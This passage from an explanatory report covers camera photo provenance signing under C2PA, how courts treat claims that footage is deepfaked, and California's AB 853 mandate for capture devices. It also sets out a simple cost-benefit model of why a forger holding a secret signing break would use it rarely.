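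Courts can reject a claim that footage is fake if no evidence supports it, but a foreign ministry's spokesman can make such a claim in public without having to provide any. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario case cited in guidance that Canada's judges received in 2026. The court acknowledged that deepfakes are real and getting better, but it dismissed the claim that somebody had tampered with police body-camera footage because there was no evidence of it.

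People may also disbelieve a witness whose device can't sign photographs. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust in a file. It also cites C2PA's own study of possible harms, which says that using its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that states might abuse the system. Details such as location make a picture easier to verify, but they may also help somebody find the person who took it. Reuters released only two photographs from the Ukraine project, along with their records, partly to protect the people involved.

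### California's mandate

California's AB 853, enacted on 13 October 2025, will bring provenance data to many more cameras. Its section on makers of "capture devices", reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.3.3* (2025), applies to devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028, so models in production before then appear to be exempt. Makers must let users include a "latent disclosure", which is information in the file that software can read, and must switch it on by default. The disclosure must state the manufacturer, the device's name and version number, and the time and date.

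This section of the law sets no security standard for the signing key. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, makers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate, so a maker could probably obey the law with a product at assurance Level 1, whose key a skilled owner might be able to copy. The required information doesn't include the assurance level either.

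Mayer Brown (2025) notes that companies that only assemble devices are exempt. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) puts the civil penalty at $5,000 per violation.

From 1 January 2027, the law also requires large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows such specifications, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, and AGORA says they must disclose it too. A forger who breaks one cheap camera could then get platforms with millions of users to pass on a false credential.

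The mandate could also make it harder for a maker to respond when its signing system is compromised. A maker that suspended signing in 2029, as Nikon did in 2025, might be violating the law, unless it could argue that secure signing was no longer technically feasible. Regulators should settle this question in advance, because a maker that fears penalties might leave a broken system running.

### A break that nobody announces

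After Horshack and Buchanan published their forgeries, Nikon could revoke certificates, Google could remove a label, and editors could stop relying on the affected devices. None of them can respond this way to a method that a forger keeps secret, and the forger has a good reason to use it rarely.

Suppose a forgery would be worth *V* to the forger, each use has a probability *p* of exposing the method, and the method is worth *W* if it stays secret for later. Using it makes sense only if

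*V* > *pW*.

If *p* is 2% and *W* is €5 million (both invented figures), the forger should pass up anything worth less than €100,000. A faked photo of a dented car isn't worth the risk, but a picture that could swing an election or justify a military attack may well be. The forger therefore makes few forgeries and picks them because the stakes are high.

Sparing use also makes discovery unlikely. If each forgery has the same probability *p* of being noticed, the probability that *k* forgeries all go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 2%, that is about 82% for ten forgeries and almost zero for 500. An insurance fraud ring, which needs many forgeries, would probably expose its method, but an intelligence agency that needed a picture every year or two could keep its method secret for a decade. Apple's running score for each sensor is limited in the same way, because it relies on drift across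 many pictures and a careful forger may submit only one.

A public break therefore casts doubt on far more photographs than a secret one, but people can adjust to it. After a secret break, editors and judges keep giving signatures weight they no longer deserve, and the few people harmed can't show what went wrong.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were convincing enough to get a person indicted. As far as the public record shows, no camera signature was involved. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The committee that writes the evidence rules learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey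 response.

Discovering a forgery years later may not help the victim much. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, another case in Capra's memo, a man alleged that the state had convicted him with manipulated body-camera video. The court found that he had brought some claims too late and that others belonged in a different kind of proceeding.
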